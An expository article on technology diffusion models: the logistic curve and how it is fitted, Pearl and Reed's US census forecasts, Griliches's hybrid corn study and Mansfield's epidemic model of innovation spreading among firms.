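# Technology diffusion curves: logistic, Fisher–Pry, epidemic and Bass models and how they are fitted

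## What a diffusion curve is and how a logistic curve is fitted

A diffusion curve shows how many people, households or firms use a new technology at each date. The number of users grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off once nearly everyone who wants the technology has it, so the curve looks like a stretched-out S. Economists have drawn such curves for seed and machinery, marketing researchers for television sets, and energy analysts for coal and gas.

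Most of the models in use are based on the logistic curve. Epidemic models of adoption among firms, the Fisher–Pry model of one technology replacing another and the Bass model of new consumer goods all reuse or extend it. Manufacturers and governments fit these models to predict where a curve will level off while it is still rising. Whether the early part of a curve contains enough information to do this has been in question since the logistic was first used for a serious forecast.

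In a hypothetical town of 10,000 households, 8,000 will eventually get a dishwasher, while the rest have no room for one or prefer to wash by hand. A household becomes an adopter when it gets its first dishwasher. The final number of adopters, 8,000, is the ceiling, written K in the formulas. The inflection point is the moment when the number of new adopters per year is highest; after it, growth slows. The hazard rate is the chance that someone who has not yet adopted does so in the next period. If 2,000 households own a dishwasher at the start of a year and 2,800 at its end, then 800 of the 6,000 households that had yet to adopt but eventually would have done so, a hazard rate of about 13 per cent. This calculation excludes the 2,000 households that will never buy a dishwasher, but in practice nobody knows that number while the technology is still spreading.

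### The logistic equation

Suppose that households buy a dishwasher after hearing about it from an owner. Let F be the number of owners, and let k be the number of buyers that each owner would bring in per year if everyone they talked to were still without one. At the start that is nearly true. Later, more and more of the conversations take place between two owners and lead to nothing. If owners talk to eventual buyers at random, the useful part of the conversations is the part of the 8,000 that has not bought yet, which is 1 − F/K. The number of new owners per year is then

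dF/dt = kF(1 − F/K)

Without the bracket, growth would be exponential. The bracket slows it as F approaches K. The product is largest when F is half of K, so the inflection point of a logistic curve is always at half the ceiling, where the curve rises by kK/4 a year. Dividing new adopters per year by K − F gives the hazard rate, kF/K, so the chance of adopting rises in proportion to the share that has already adopted, from almost zero up to k.

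To get from the rate to the curve, put everything that contains F on one side. Since 1/[F(1 − F/K)] equals 1/F + 1/(K − F), the equation becomes

[1/F + 1/(K − F)] dF = k dt

Integrating both sides gives ln F − ln(K − F) = kt plus a constant. Let t0 be the date of the inflection point. At that date F equals K − F, the left side is zero, and the constant has to be −kt0. Hence

ln[F/(K − F)] = k(t − t0)

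The ratio F/(K − F), adopters against those still to come, is the odds, and its logarithm is the log-odds. On this scale the S turns into a straight line with slope k, the growth rate. Kleidon, Lesch and Conser (2025), in *Electricity in international comparison*, plot the spread of wind and solar power this way, because a plain share on a logarithmic axis bends as the market fills up while the odds stay straight. Solving for F gives the curve itself:

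F = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

The ceiling K, the steepness k and the date t0 when adoption reaches half the ceiling determine a logistic curve. The takeover time, which is the time adoption takes to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling, depends only on k. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10 per cent and 9 to 1 at 90 per cent, so the log-odds rise from −2.197 to 2.197, a difference of 4.39. Since the log-odds rise by k per year, the takeover time is 4.39/k years.

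The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the logistic equation in 1838 as a law of population, and named the curve "logistic" in a memoir of 1845. Shulman (1997), in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, translates the main passages. Verhulst held that a population grows by a constant percentage until good land becomes hard to find, and more slowly from then on. He noted that many hypotheses about the slowing were possible and chose the simplest, that the percentage growth rate falls linearly as the population rises. This assumption makes the curve symmetric. The Gompertz curve, which the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) lists as the other S-curve most used in technology forecasting, has an earlier inflection point.

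Verhulst's papers were forgotten. In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed, at Johns Hopkins University, independently derived the same equation. Part of their reasoning resembled the dishwasher story. Settlers in an empty country urge their friends to come, and their prosperity draws strangers, until the room runs out. But the equation can hold without meetings or persuasion, and an S-curve can also arise when people merely differ in when a purchase becomes worthwhile.

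### An example worked by hand

If k is 0.5 a year and the inflection point falls in year 0, then k(t − t0) is −1 two years earlier. The share of the ceiling at that date is 1/(1 + 2.718) = 0.269, or 2,152 of 8,000 households. The values for other dates are calculated the same way.

| Year | k(t − t0) | Share of ceiling | Households | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −4 | 1.8% | 144 | |
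| −6 | −3 | 4.7% | 379 | × 2.64 |
| −4 | −2 | 11.9% | 954 | × 2.51 |
| −2 | −1 | 26.9% | 2,152 | × 2.26 |
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 4,000 | × 1.86 |
| 2 | 1 | 73.1% | 5,848 | × 1.46 |
| 4 | 2 | 88.1% | 7,046 | × 1.20 |
| 6 | 3 | 95.3% | 7,621 | × 1.08 |
| 8 | 4 | 98.2% | 7,856 | × 1.03 |

The takeover time is 4.39/0.5, or 8.8 years. The number of households with dishwashers rises from 800 to 7,200 between 4.4 years before the inflection point and 4.4 years after it.

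The same calculation can be reversed to find k from two counts and a known ceiling. If the ceiling is 8,000 and the counts are 954 in year −4 and 5,848 in year 2, the odds are 954/7,046 = 0.135 and 5,848/2,152 = 2.72, and their natural logarithms are −2 and 1. The log-odds rose by 3 in six years, so k is 3/6 = 0.5 per year.

The weak point of this fit is the ceiling, K = 8,000. If the two counts came from years −4 and −2 instead, and the ceiling had to be guessed, a guess of 8,000 would again give k = 0.5. A guess of 10,000, which assumes that every household in town will buy a dishwasher, would give k = 0.48, and a guess of 4,000 would give k = 0.66. All three curves pass exactly through both counts, but they level off thousands of dishwashers apart.

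### Estimating the curve from real counts

There are usually more than two counts, and they scatter around any curve, so fitting needs a rule for choosing the best parameters. Ordinary least squares fits a straight line to the log-odds by minimizing the sum of squared vertical gaps, and it needs a value of K beforehand. Nonlinear least squares fits the S-curve directly, choosing the K, k and t0 that minimize the sum of squared gaps between the curve and the counts. Maximum likelihood assumes a form for the random scatter in the data and picks the parameters that make the observed counts most probable. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if this assumption is wrong, the estimates can stay wrong however much data is collected.

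These rules can give different answers from the same data, partly because they weight the years differently. The log-odds scale magnifies both ends of the curve, as Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979) remind readers of their charts in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*. If a count misses 50 dishwashers when the town has 144, the log-odds drop by 0.43, equivalent to more than ten months of growth. Missing 50 when the town has 4,000 causes an error equivalent to less than three weeks. A straight-line fit that weights all points equally therefore depends heavily on the earliest, least reliable counts. Nonlinear least squares on the raw numbers gives a gap of 50 the same weight in every year, so the small early counts hardly affect the result.

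The early part of a logistic curve looks like exponential growth whatever its ceiling, and this is the main difficulty in fitting one by any method. Dividing the logistic equation by F gives a percentage growth rate of k(1 − F/K), which the ceiling K barely lowers while F is small. The statistician G. Udny Yule noted in 1925, in an address that Shulman reprints, that the growth can at first hardly be told from a geometric progression. If the town starts with 144 dishwashers and k = 0.5, then after two years it has about 370 owners with a ceiling of 4,000, about 380 with a ceiling of 8,000, and about 390 with no ceiling. An inaccurate count or a slightly different k would hide differences of that size. The errors also don't cancel out on average. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that standard fits tend to put the ceiling too low, sometimes even when the data cover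 30 per cent of the curve.

### Fit and forecast

A fitted curve's parameters are chosen to match the data, so some of its agreement with those data comes from the fitting itself. A forecast covers dates that were not used in the fitting, and a curve that fits well can still forecast badly. The American census provides an unusually clear example, because Pearl and Reed published their curve and then kept checking it.

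Pearl and Reed fitted a logistic curve to the thirteen US censuses from 1790 to 1910. They estimated a ceiling of 197.27 million people and a growth rate of 0.0313 a year, which gives a takeover time (from 10% to 90% of the ceiling) of about 140 years. The curve was within about a million of every census count. Its inflection point fell in 1914, four years after the last census, so the estimate of the ceiling relied entirely on data from the lower half of the curve.

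Twenty years later Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, compared the forecast with three new censuses. It was 1.6 per cent too high for 1920, a quarter of a per cent too low for 1930 and 3.7 per cent too high for 1940. They then fitted a second logistic to all sixteen counts, and its ceiling was only 184 million. The second curve's root-mean-square error over the sixteen censuses was 0.88 million, against 1.37 million for the first. They declined to say which curve would forecast 1950 better.

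The later counts below come from LibreTexts' *United States Population Chart*, whose totals are slightly higher than those Pearl used (0.8 million higher in 1940).

| Year | Counted (millions) | Curve fitted to 1790–1910 | Curve fitted to 1790–1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 105.7 | 107.4 | 106.1 |
| 1930 | 122.8 | 122.4 | 120.1 |
| 1940 | 131.4 | 136.3 | 132.8 |
| 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 | 143.8 |
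| 1960 | 179.3 | 159.2 | 153.0 |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 167.9 | 160.4 |
| Ceiling | | 197.3 | 184.0 |

The curve that fitted better made the worse forecast, because the slow growth of the 1930s had lowered its ceiling by 13 million and did not last. By 1970 the population had passed both ceilings, and in 2010 it was 309 million.

Pearl and his colleagues could defend their forecast because they had always said that a population follows its logistic only if nothing serious changes in the circumstances of its growth. The condition is reasonable but hard to use. In 1940 they could not tell whether the shortfall was a passing fluctuation or the start of a new trend, and a forecast predicts little if any miss can be blamed on changed circumstances. Pearl and Reed had warned at the start of their 1920 paper that fitting a curve to past data cannot demonstrate the law behind the change. *Parameter uncertainty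 in dynamical models* (2026) makes a related point about epidemics, where the parameters of a growth model can stay uncertain even though the fitted curve follows the case counts closely.

The usual safeguard is an out-of-sample forecast, which means fitting the curve without the latest observations and checking how well it predicts them. Meade and Islam (2001), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, conclude from the literature that short-term forecasts are a good indicator of whether a diffusion model is appropriate. Such forecasts are useful for choosing between models and probably rule out many bad ones, but they are a much weaker check on the ceiling. Pearl and Reed's first curve passed this kind of test in 1920 and again in 1930, the second time with an error of a quarter of a per cent, yet its ceiling was more than 100 million people too low.

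## Hybrid corn in the United States: three numbers for each region

Pearl and Reed fitted one curve to one population, so they could not find out what a ceiling depends on. Hybrid corn provides many curves for the same technology, because American farmers switched to it at different dates and speeds in different states between the 1930s and the 1960s. In his University of Chicago doctoral thesis, *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) fitted a logistic curve to each of 31 states and then looked for economic reasons why the curves differed. His article of the same title, published that year, drew economists into the study of diffusion.

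### A seed for each locality

In ordinary corn, the wind carries pollen from plant to plant, and farmers used to save seed from their best ears. To make hybrid seed, a breeder first fertilizes plants with their own pollen for four or more years. The resulting inbred lines are weak and yield little, but crossing two unrelated lines restores vigour, and some crosses do much better than the original corn. The geneticist George Shull suggested the method in 1908. It was impractical at first because the seed had to grow on a weak inbred plant, which made it scarce and expensive. In 1918 Donald Jones, at the Connecticut experiment station, solved this by crossing two hybrids with each other.

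No single hybrid suited the whole country. Each hybrid needs a growing season of a certain length, and season length depends mostly on latitude, so corn bred for Iowa had a fair chance of succeeding in Illinois but a poor one in Alabama. The Southeast also had insects and plant diseases that Corn Belt breeders had not had to deal with. Griliches called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing" because breeders had to develop new hybrids for each area. Corn Belt farmers could buy good hybrids in the early 1930s, but Southern farmers had to wait until the mid-1940s, so that delay does not show that they were reluctant to adopt hybrid corn.

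The figures came from the US Department of Agriculture, which sent farmers a questionnaire every year and estimated the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed. It published the state figures from 1933 on. Griliches also obtained unpublished figures for crop-reporting districts and used 132 of the 249. The Department usually divides a state into nine of these districts. The curves measure acreage, not the number of farmers using hybrid seed. Iowa farmers usually tried the new seed on a small part of their land first, so a curve rose both when new farmers adopted it and when earlier users planted more of it.

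### The fit, step by step

Griliches first set the ceiling, K, by eye. He plotted the percentages on logistic graph paper, which has a log-odds scale, and varied K until the points lay roughly on a straight line. If K is too high, the points bend down at the top because use levels off below the assumed ceiling. If K is too low, they bend up, and the log-odds become undefined once the percentage reaches K.

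He then dropped every observation below 5 or above 95 per cent of the ceiling, because the log-odds magnify errors there. That left between 6 and 16 points per curve. An ordinary least-squares regression through them gave the line

ln[P/(K − P)] = a + bt

where P is the percentage of corn acreage under hybrids and t counts the years from 1940. The slope b is the growth rate that the previous section called k. With a slope of 1.00, the acreage goes from 12 to 88 per cent of the ceiling in four years.

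The constant a only fixes the curve's position in time, so Griliches converted it into a date. A logistic curve has no starting point because it never reaches zero, so he set the origin at the date when an area passed 10 per cent of its ceiling. The log-odds at that point are −2.2, so the origin is (−2.2 − a)/b. He argued that seed was on sale in commercial quantities by then. As a check, he searched state yield tests for the year in which hybrids first clearly beat the old varieties. The two sets of dates ranked the areas almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.93), with the 10 per cent date about two years later.

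Iowa's slope is 1.02 and its origin is 4.34 years before 1940, so a is about 2.2. The curve then gives 5 per cent for 1935 and 90 per cent for 1940, compared with official estimates of 6 and 90 per cent.

The table holds the estimates for eight of the 31 states. The takeover times follow from the slopes.

| State | Origin | Slope | Takeover time (years) | Ceiling | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 1935.5 | 0.79 | 5.6 | 100% | 0.99 |
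| Iowa | 1935.7 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% | 0.99 |
| Wisconsin | 1936.5 | 0.69 | 6.4 | 91% | 0.99 |
| North Dakota | 1939.4 | 0.43 | 10.2 | 65% | 0.96 |
| Kansas | 1940.4 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 94% | 0.97 |
| Texas | 1943.6 | 0.55 | 8.0 | 78% | 0.98 |
| Mississippi | 1944.8 | 0.36 | 12.2 | 60% | 0.98 |
| Alabama | 1947.8 | 0.51 | 8.6 | 80% | 0.99 |

The last column, r², is the share of the variation in the log-odds that the straight line accounts for. It lies between 0.89 and 0.99 in all 31 states, but these values overstate how good the fit is. Griliches advised caution because r² here describes the transformed line and leaves out the extreme years. He had also chosen each ceiling to make the line straight. The Department had told its state statisticians to adjust doubtful figures with a growth curve, so some of the smoothness may have been in the data before he fitted anything. After reading the Department's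 correspondence, he concluded that this mattered little, because nobody had prescribed a particular curve and the figures still varied irregularly from year to year. He was probably right about Iowa, but his conclusion is less reassuring for the marginal corn areas, where he thought the estimates were less reliable anyway.

The slope also depends on the area chosen. Seven of the nine Illinois districts that Griliches fitted have a higher slope than the state's 0.79. The districts switched to hybrid corn at different dates, so the curve for the whole state rises more slowly than most of the district curves.

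### Economic reasons for the three numbers

Griliches attributed the date of origin to the seed companies, which would enter first where they expected to earn most. He measured the market by its density, which is corn acreage multiplied by the ceiling, as a share of all farmland. Denser areas did get hybrids earlier, but across the states the correlation between density and date of origin was only −0.44. The date of origin correlated more strongly, at 0.82, with the date at which a neighbouring area had started, and when he put both variables in one regression he could not separate their effects. The companies may have entered the most profitable markets first, or hybrid corn may have spread outwards from Iowa, where density was highest.

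To separate the two, he pooled the districts by the year in which they reached 10 per cent, which gave sixteen groups, and the correlation with density rose to −0.82. This correlation is inflated, because averaging within groups removes most of the scatter between districts, and the groups were formed from the date he wanted to explain. Pooling by the growing regions that a large seed company used gave −0.69. The historical details are more persuasive. The decisive breeding work took place in Connecticut, yet commercial production took off in the middle of the Corn Belt. South-eastern Pennsylvania, where corn growing was more concentrated than in the districts around it, switched before any of them. Company executives also told him that they chose where to go by the size of the market.

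He explained the slope by what farmers stood to gain. A big advantage is easier to notice than a small one, so farmers need fewer seasons to convince themselves. The gain per farm depends on the extra bushels per acre and on how many acres of corn the farm has. Breeders generally put the advantage of hybrids at 15 to 20 per cent everywhere, which makes the gain in bushels larger where yields were already high. For the 31 states Griliches estimated

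bK = constant + 0.006 × (corn acres per farm) + 0.017 × (bushels per acre before hybrids)

Griliches used bK instead of b so that the speed refers to all corn acreage, not only the part below the ceiling. An extra ten bushels per acre is associated with an increase of 0.17 in bK, a sixth of Iowa's value. The two variables accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in bK among states and 61 per cent among districts, and both coefficients were at least three times their standard errors.

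This is a respectable result for two crude variables, but yield before hybrids was a stand-in for the hybrid advantage. Griliches had three sets of direct measurements, from a farmers' survey, a government count and the experiment stations. They showed no relation to one another in the states where he compared them. Averaged over several years, the survey figures did nearly as well in the district regressions as the old yields.

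He used the same two variables, acres per farm and old yields, to explain the ceiling. Where the average gain is large, every farmer profits and switches, but where it is small, some would lose money on the seed. Many southern farms grew a little corn on their worst land to feed the family, the mules and a cow, and had no use for more. The two variables accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in ceilings between states, but only 39 per cent in the 86 districts with ceilings below 100 per cent, even with capital per farm added.

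### Profit or social position

Rural sociologists had already explained the spread of hybrid corn differently. In 1943 Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross reported from interviews with Iowa farmers that younger and better-educated men took up the seed sooner and that neighbours influenced one another. Griliches did not dispute this, but he held that such traits help predict which farmers in a county adopt first and average out over whole regions, where profit determines adoption. When he added the Department's index of farm living standards to his slope regressions, its coefficient was not significantly different from zero.

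In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, a summary in *Science*, Griliches (1960) conceded that the two kinds of explanation are hard to tell apart. "Poor people and poor corn are very closely correlated", he wrote, so slow adoption in the South fits either one. His best counterexample was the western edge of the Corn Belt, in the Dakotas and the western parts of Kansas and Nebraska. Farmers there were not poor, but the land was bad for corn and hybrids spread slowly.

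The sociologists replied in their own journal that a farmer has to find the new seed compatible with existing practice and hear of it from someone he trusts. Griliches answered that such things affect how profitable the seed is, or seems to be, and that setting them against profit was a "false dichotomy". The economic historian Paul David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, considered this partly a retreat. Griliches's answer also broadened the notion of profit to include every objection, which makes his claim difficult to test. He had predicted at the end of his thesis that, wherever farmers seemed to ignore a profitable change, a closer look would show that it had been less profitable than it appeared.

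Two later studies cast doubt on the profit explanation in different ways. Skinner and Staiger (2005), in *Technology Adoption From Hybrid Corn to Beta Blockers*, found that some states were consistently early to adopt hybrid corn, tractors and effective treatments for heart attacks. Adoption was closely associated with social capital (roughly, trust and civic ties) and with high-school graduation rates in 1928, but not with income per head. Corn yields can hardly explain why doctors prescribe a heart drug, so something else about these states must have influenced adoption. This contradicts Griliches's belief that social variables differ too little between regions to matter, although profit could still have played a part.

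Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, questioned whether hybrids were profitable in the early years. Seed cost 6 dollars a bushel in Iowa during the Depression, and a bushel planted two acres. A farmer who expected to sell corn for 32 cents a bushel needed about nine extra bushels per acre to cover the cost of seed, but the state's field tests showed gains of four to six. Sutch explains adoption more by a publicity campaign by the Department of Agriculture, whose head, Henry Wallace, had founded the leading hybrid seed company, and by the droughts of 1934 and 1936, which some hybrids survived better.

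Meyers and Rhode (2020), in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, recovered Griliches's district data from his papers and tested the drought argument. Hybrids tolerated heat better than the old varieties in Iowa between 1928 and 1942, but not in the other states they examined. They also point out that the cost in Sutch's calculation was not fixed. Some sellers gave farmers enough seed for half a field and took the difference in yield as payment. These farmers risked little, so the 3 dollars an acre probably overstates the cost early adopters faced. Profit and drought may both have influenced adoption in Iowa, and a fitted slope cannot show how much each contributed.

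### What happened to the ceilings

Griliches knew that a ceiling might change with better hybrids, a better market for corn or large changes in acreage. He suspected that southern ceilings had already shifted, but he treated ceilings as constant. In 1960 he expected the South to settle at 70 to 80 per cent, which was higher than his 1957 estimates for some states, such as 60 per cent for Mississippi and 53 per cent for Louisiana. He wrote that the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas had already reached their final level of 30 to 60 per cent.

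Dixon (1980), in *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, re-estimated the state curves with newer data and improved methods, and reassessed how far profitability explained their speed. According to Meyers and Rhode's summary, hybrid corn continued to spread through the late 1950s and the 1960s, past the ceilings that Griliches had used, and Dixon took the final level to be nearly 100 per cent almost everywhere. Sutch puts the hybrid share of national corn acreage at 0.1 per cent in 1933 and 96.3 per cent in 1960. State totals are a weaker test of the forecast for the dry western districts, because a state could approach 100 per cent even if an area that grew little corn lagged behind.

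The method therefore worked best in Iowa, Illinois and Indiana, where hybrids took over the whole corn acreage and the ceiling hardly needed estimating, because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent. Where Griliches had to infer a lower ceiling from an apparent slowdown in adoption, the slowdown turned out to be temporary or had never happened.

Alabama illustrates how little evidence there was for choosing a ceiling. Its fitted curve, with a ceiling of 80 per cent, reached half that ceiling in 1952, and Griliches's data ended in the middle of the decade. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent and a slope of 0.445 instead of 0.51 gives the same values in 1948 (about 9 per cent) and 1954 (about 58 per cent). Between those years the two curves are never more than three percentage points apart, but by 1960 the first is at 79 per cent and the second at 95. It would have been very hard to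 distinguish them using estimates from a postal survey that about seven in ten farmers did not answer, especially by eye on graph paper. Setting a ceiling too low also inflates the slope, so any errors in the southern ceilings carried over into the regressions that explained slopes by profit, although the adjustment from b to bK will have changed the size of those errors.

The reason the ceilings rose is less certain. Breeders kept improving the seed, and Meyers and Rhode show that its price fell from about 3.5 times that of ordinary seed in the late 1930s to 1.8 times in the mid-1950s. Both changes would make hybrids profitable on more land, which fits Griliches's theory of the ceiling but not a model in which the ceiling is fixed.

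Griliches published a response to Dixon, according to AcaWiki's *Hybrid corn*. In *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"*, Griliches (1998) later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with the logistic curve, because it makes time the only changing influence on adoption. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried making each year's hybrid share in the districts of Kansas depend on the recent profit from switching as well as a time trend. The trend alone accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation, and profit added 1 to 4 percentage points. He concluded that last year's profit was a poor measure of what farmers expected.

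### A curve without a theory

David's more basic criticism is that Griliches gave no theoretical reason why adoption should follow a logistic curve, and no economic account of why farmers in a region did not all switch as soon as good seed was on sale. Griliches himself had called the choice of the logistic somewhat arbitrary and noted that the cumulative normal curve was almost indistinguishable from it over the usual range. He preferred the logistic because it was simpler to fit and easier to interpret. He wanted a summary of the data that was a little more sophisticated than an average.

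A curve that only summarizes the data is enough to compare Iowa with Alabama, and the broad pattern in the origins and slopes doesn't depend on a theory of the curve. Forecasting the ceiling also requires assuming that whatever has shaped the curve so far will keep acting in the same way, and the study gave no reason to expect that.

David also doubts that the slope measures profit as Griliches supposed. A single curve for all the states would rise more slowly than the Corn Belt curves, and its low slope would suggest that hybrids were less profitable for the nation than for Iowa. But part of the slowness would only reflect the different dates at which seed became available. The same could be true within a state or district. Farms differ in size, in access to credit, and in the fertilizer equipment and water that hybrids needed to do well, so some farmers may have been right to wait even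 when they knew all about the new seed. David based his threshold model of diffusion on such differences. The economist Edwin Mansfield kept the logistic curve and in 1961 gave it the theoretical explanation that Griliches had left out, the spread of information from users to non-users.

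## Twelve industrial innovations: Mansfield's epidemic model

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, asked how quickly the other firms in an industry follow once one has introduced a new technique, and why some techniques spread much faster than others. A brewery or railroad that buys new equipment ties up money for years, so it has more reason to wait and see how its competitors fare than a farmer, who could try hybrid seed on a few acres and go back to the old seed the next spring. Griliches had used government figures, but Mansfield had to build his own data set, which recorded when each large firm first used each technique.

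Mansfield's study covered twelve innovations, three in each of four American industries. Mansfield (1965), in *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry*, puts the time until all major railroads used the diesel locomotive at about 15 years. Centralized traffic control, which lets one dispatcher set signals and switches over a long stretch of line, took about 25 years, and car retarders, which are brakes in the track that slow freight cars rolling into a sorting yard, took about 30. By contrast, all the major brewers had tin cans and pallet-loading machines within ten years. On average, it took five to ten years for half the firms in an industry to start using an innovation, according to Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*.

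### From the firms' decisions to a logistic curve

Let K be the number of major firms in an industry and F the number that already use the innovation. The hazard rate in year t is then

h = [F(t+1) − F(t)] / [K − F(t)]

Mansfield assumed that h depends on the share of firms that have already adopted, x = F/K, on the profitability of the innovation, π, and on the size of the investment, S. The more firms use a technique, the more the others know about it and the less risky it looks. Higher profitability should also speed up adoption, and a larger investment should slow it down.

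Nobody knew the exact form of this dependence, so he approximated it by a Taylor expansion, which replaces an unknown smooth function with a sum of powers and products of its variables. Up to the second order, the sum is

h = a₀ + a₁x + a₂π + a₃S + a₄xπ + a₅xS + a₆πS + a₇π² + a₈S² + a₉x²

He then dropped the last term, a₉x². What remains is a straight line in x:

h = A + kx, where k = a₁ + a₄π + a₅S

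and A collects all the terms that do not contain x. Over short periods h is (dF/dt)/(K − F), so

dF/dt = (K − F)(A + kF/K)

Finally, he assumed that the number of adopters approaches zero the further back in time one goes. This requires A to be zero, because with a positive A the curve would reach zero at a definite date. The result is the logistic equation, dF/dt = kF(1 − F/K), whose growth rate k is linear in profitability and in the size of the investment.

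For example, suppose an industry has 20 major firms and k is 0.4. When 5 firms use the innovation, the hazard rate is 0.4 × 5/20, or 10 per cent, and 1.5 of the other 15 firms adopt in the next year. When 10 firms use it, the hazard rate is 20 per cent and 2 firms adopt.

Economists call this an epidemic model because the same equation describes an infection passing from sick people to healthy ones. Here the logistic shape comes from the two simplifications. Metcalfe points out that with the x² term the curve would not be logistic, and that Mansfield defended leaving it out on the ground that it did not improve the fit. Setting A to zero matters more for the interpretation. A is the chance that a firm adopts when no other firm has done so, and without it the model has no explanation for the first adopter and makes every later adoption depend on earlier ones. (The Bass model keeps a constant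 of this kind.)

The economist Stephen Davies concluded that Mansfield's model is only an ingenious application of the epidemic equation, and that nothing economic would be lost by starting from that equation (reported in Thirtle and Ruttan's 1986 survey, *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion*). His objection seems fair about the shape of the curve. The model's economic content is the testable claim that k rises with profitability and falls with the size of the investment.

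### Twelve growth rates and one regression

Mansfield estimated the model in two stages, as Griliches had done. He first fitted a straight line to the log-odds for each innovation by weighted least squares, which can reduce the influence of the unreliable ends of the curve. This gave him twelve growth rates. He took the ceiling K to be the number of major firms in his sample, so he did not have to estimate it.

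The correlation between the log-odds and time was above 0.89 for all twelve innovations. This only weakly supports the logistic curve, because each line was fitted to only about ten observations and the number of firms that have ever used a technique cannot fall. Many other S-curves would have fitted nearly as well.

In the second stage he regressed the twelve growth rates on profitability and investment. He measured profitability by comparing payback periods, the time an investment takes to earn back its cost. If firms usually insisted on getting their money back within four years and the innovation repaid it in two, π is 4/2 = 2. S is the initial outlay as a percentage of the average firm's total assets. The result was

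k = c + 0.530π − 0.027S

with a separate constant c for each industry. The last column of the table gives the takeover time that the equation implies for an innovation with π = 1.5 and an outlay of half a per cent of assets.

| Industry | Innovations | Constant c | Takeover time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brewing | tin can, high-speed bottle filler, pallet-loading machine | −0.29 | 9 |
| Iron and steel | by-product coke oven, continuous wide strip mill, continuous annealing line | −0.52 | 17 |
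| Bituminous coal | shuttle car, trackless mobile loader, continuous mining machine | −0.57 | 21 |
| Railroads | diesel locomotive, centralized traffic control, car retarder | −0.59 | 23 |

Profitability has a large effect in this equation. If π rises from 1.5 to 2, the takeover time on the railroads falls from about 23 years to under 10. The size of the investment matters little unless the outlay is several per cent of a firm's assets. Each industry's constant covers the other factors that make it adopt innovations quickly or slowly. Mansfield thought that conservative managers, weak finances and the attitude of railway labour might have held the railroads back, but the difference between the railroads' constant and another industry's was statistically significant only for brewing.

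The equation fits the twelve growth rates almost perfectly, with a correlation coefficient of 0.997, but it has six coefficients (four constants and two slopes) estimated from only twelve observations. Because each industry has its own constant, the slopes depend only on differences among the three innovations within each industry. The investment coefficient is a little less than twice its standard error, which is borderline with so few observations. Mansfield also tried the durability of the old equipment, the growth of the industry, the phase of the business cycle and a time trend. All had the expected sign and none was statistically significant, but a sample of twelve was probably too small to detect any but a very strong effect.

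The tin can also has far more influence on the fit than any other innovation. Its profitability π for brewers was 5.07 and its growth rate k was 2.40, a takeover time of less than two years. For the other eleven innovations, π lay between 1.2 and 2.0 and k was never above 0.55. A point so far from the others pulls the line towards itself and raises the correlation. Refitting the equation without the tin can lowers the profitability coefficient from 0.53 to about 0.38, which is still nearly six times its standard error. The investment coefficient shrinks to −0.01, less than its standard error. The data therefore still link profitability to faster diffusion, but they contain almost no evidence that large investments slow it.

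### Chance in a small industry

In the example above, 1.5 firms adopted in a year, but the actual number must be whole. Mansfield therefore also set up a stochastic version of the model, in which the hazard rate is the probability that a firm that has not yet adopted will do so. The same k can then produce many different histories.

We can calculate the size of this effect for the industry with 20 firms and k = 0.4. When F firms have adopted, the average wait for the next one is K/[kF(K − F)] years. The second firm adopts 2.6 years after the first on average, but the wait may well be six months or six years. Around the halfway mark, the average wait is only half a year. The waits between the first and last adoptions add up to about 18 years on average, with a standard deviation of about five years. Two equally profitable and equally expensive innovations could therefore easily finish spreading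 five years apart by chance.

Mansfield tested both versions and found the results "quite consistent with both". This is weaker evidence for the stochastic version than for the deterministic one, because a model that allows a wide range of histories is harder to contradict. The stochastic version is more useful for showing a problem with the second-stage regression. Even if the model is exactly right, a growth rate estimated from the adoption dates of 20 firms has a standard error of roughly a quarter of its value, but the regression treats twelve such estimates as accurate measurements. A correlation of 0.997 is higher than data of this kind should allow, probably in large part because of the tin can.

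### Large firms and successful techniques

The sample left out small firms because too little information was available about them, and Thirtle and Ruttan warn that this may have biased the estimates. Mansfield found, in data on fourteen innovations, that larger firms tended to adopt sooner. So a curve for a whole industry would probably rise more slowly than the curve for its major firms, and might level off below 100 per cent.

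All the innovations Mansfield studied had also succeeded. By the time of the study, it was clear that all the major firms would use them, so he knew the ceiling, K. A company planning to sell a new machine to steelmakers does not know how many of them will ever buy it. Griliches had trouble wherever he had to infer a ceiling below 100 per cent, and Mansfield's sample contained no such case. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether a ceiling can be estimated early.

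Counting firms also doesn't show how much each firm uses an innovation. A railroad counted as a user once it had introduced diesels, even if it still ran mostly on steam. Mansfield followed thirty randomly chosen railroads to see how long each took to raise diesels from 10 to 90 per cent of its locomotives. The average was nine years, but six railroads needed only three or four years and three needed fourteen or more. He explained these differences with a second logistic model, in which a railroad converted faster if diesels were more profitable for it, if it had more ready money and if it had started later, when the risks were better known. Thirtle and Ruttan report that this model explained about 70 per cent of the variation, which is more believable than the near-perfect fit for the twelve innovations.

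### Contagion as an assumption

The data record only the dates on which firms began to use a technique, not who had talked to whom or whether a manager had watched a competitor's new machine before ordering one. David objects that Mansfield simply assumed that information passed by word of mouth. Mansfield left out firms that weigh the cost of searching for information and suppliers who spread it by advertising. The model also treats an innovation as better than the old method for every firm from the day it appears, so only ignorance or caution can explain a delay.

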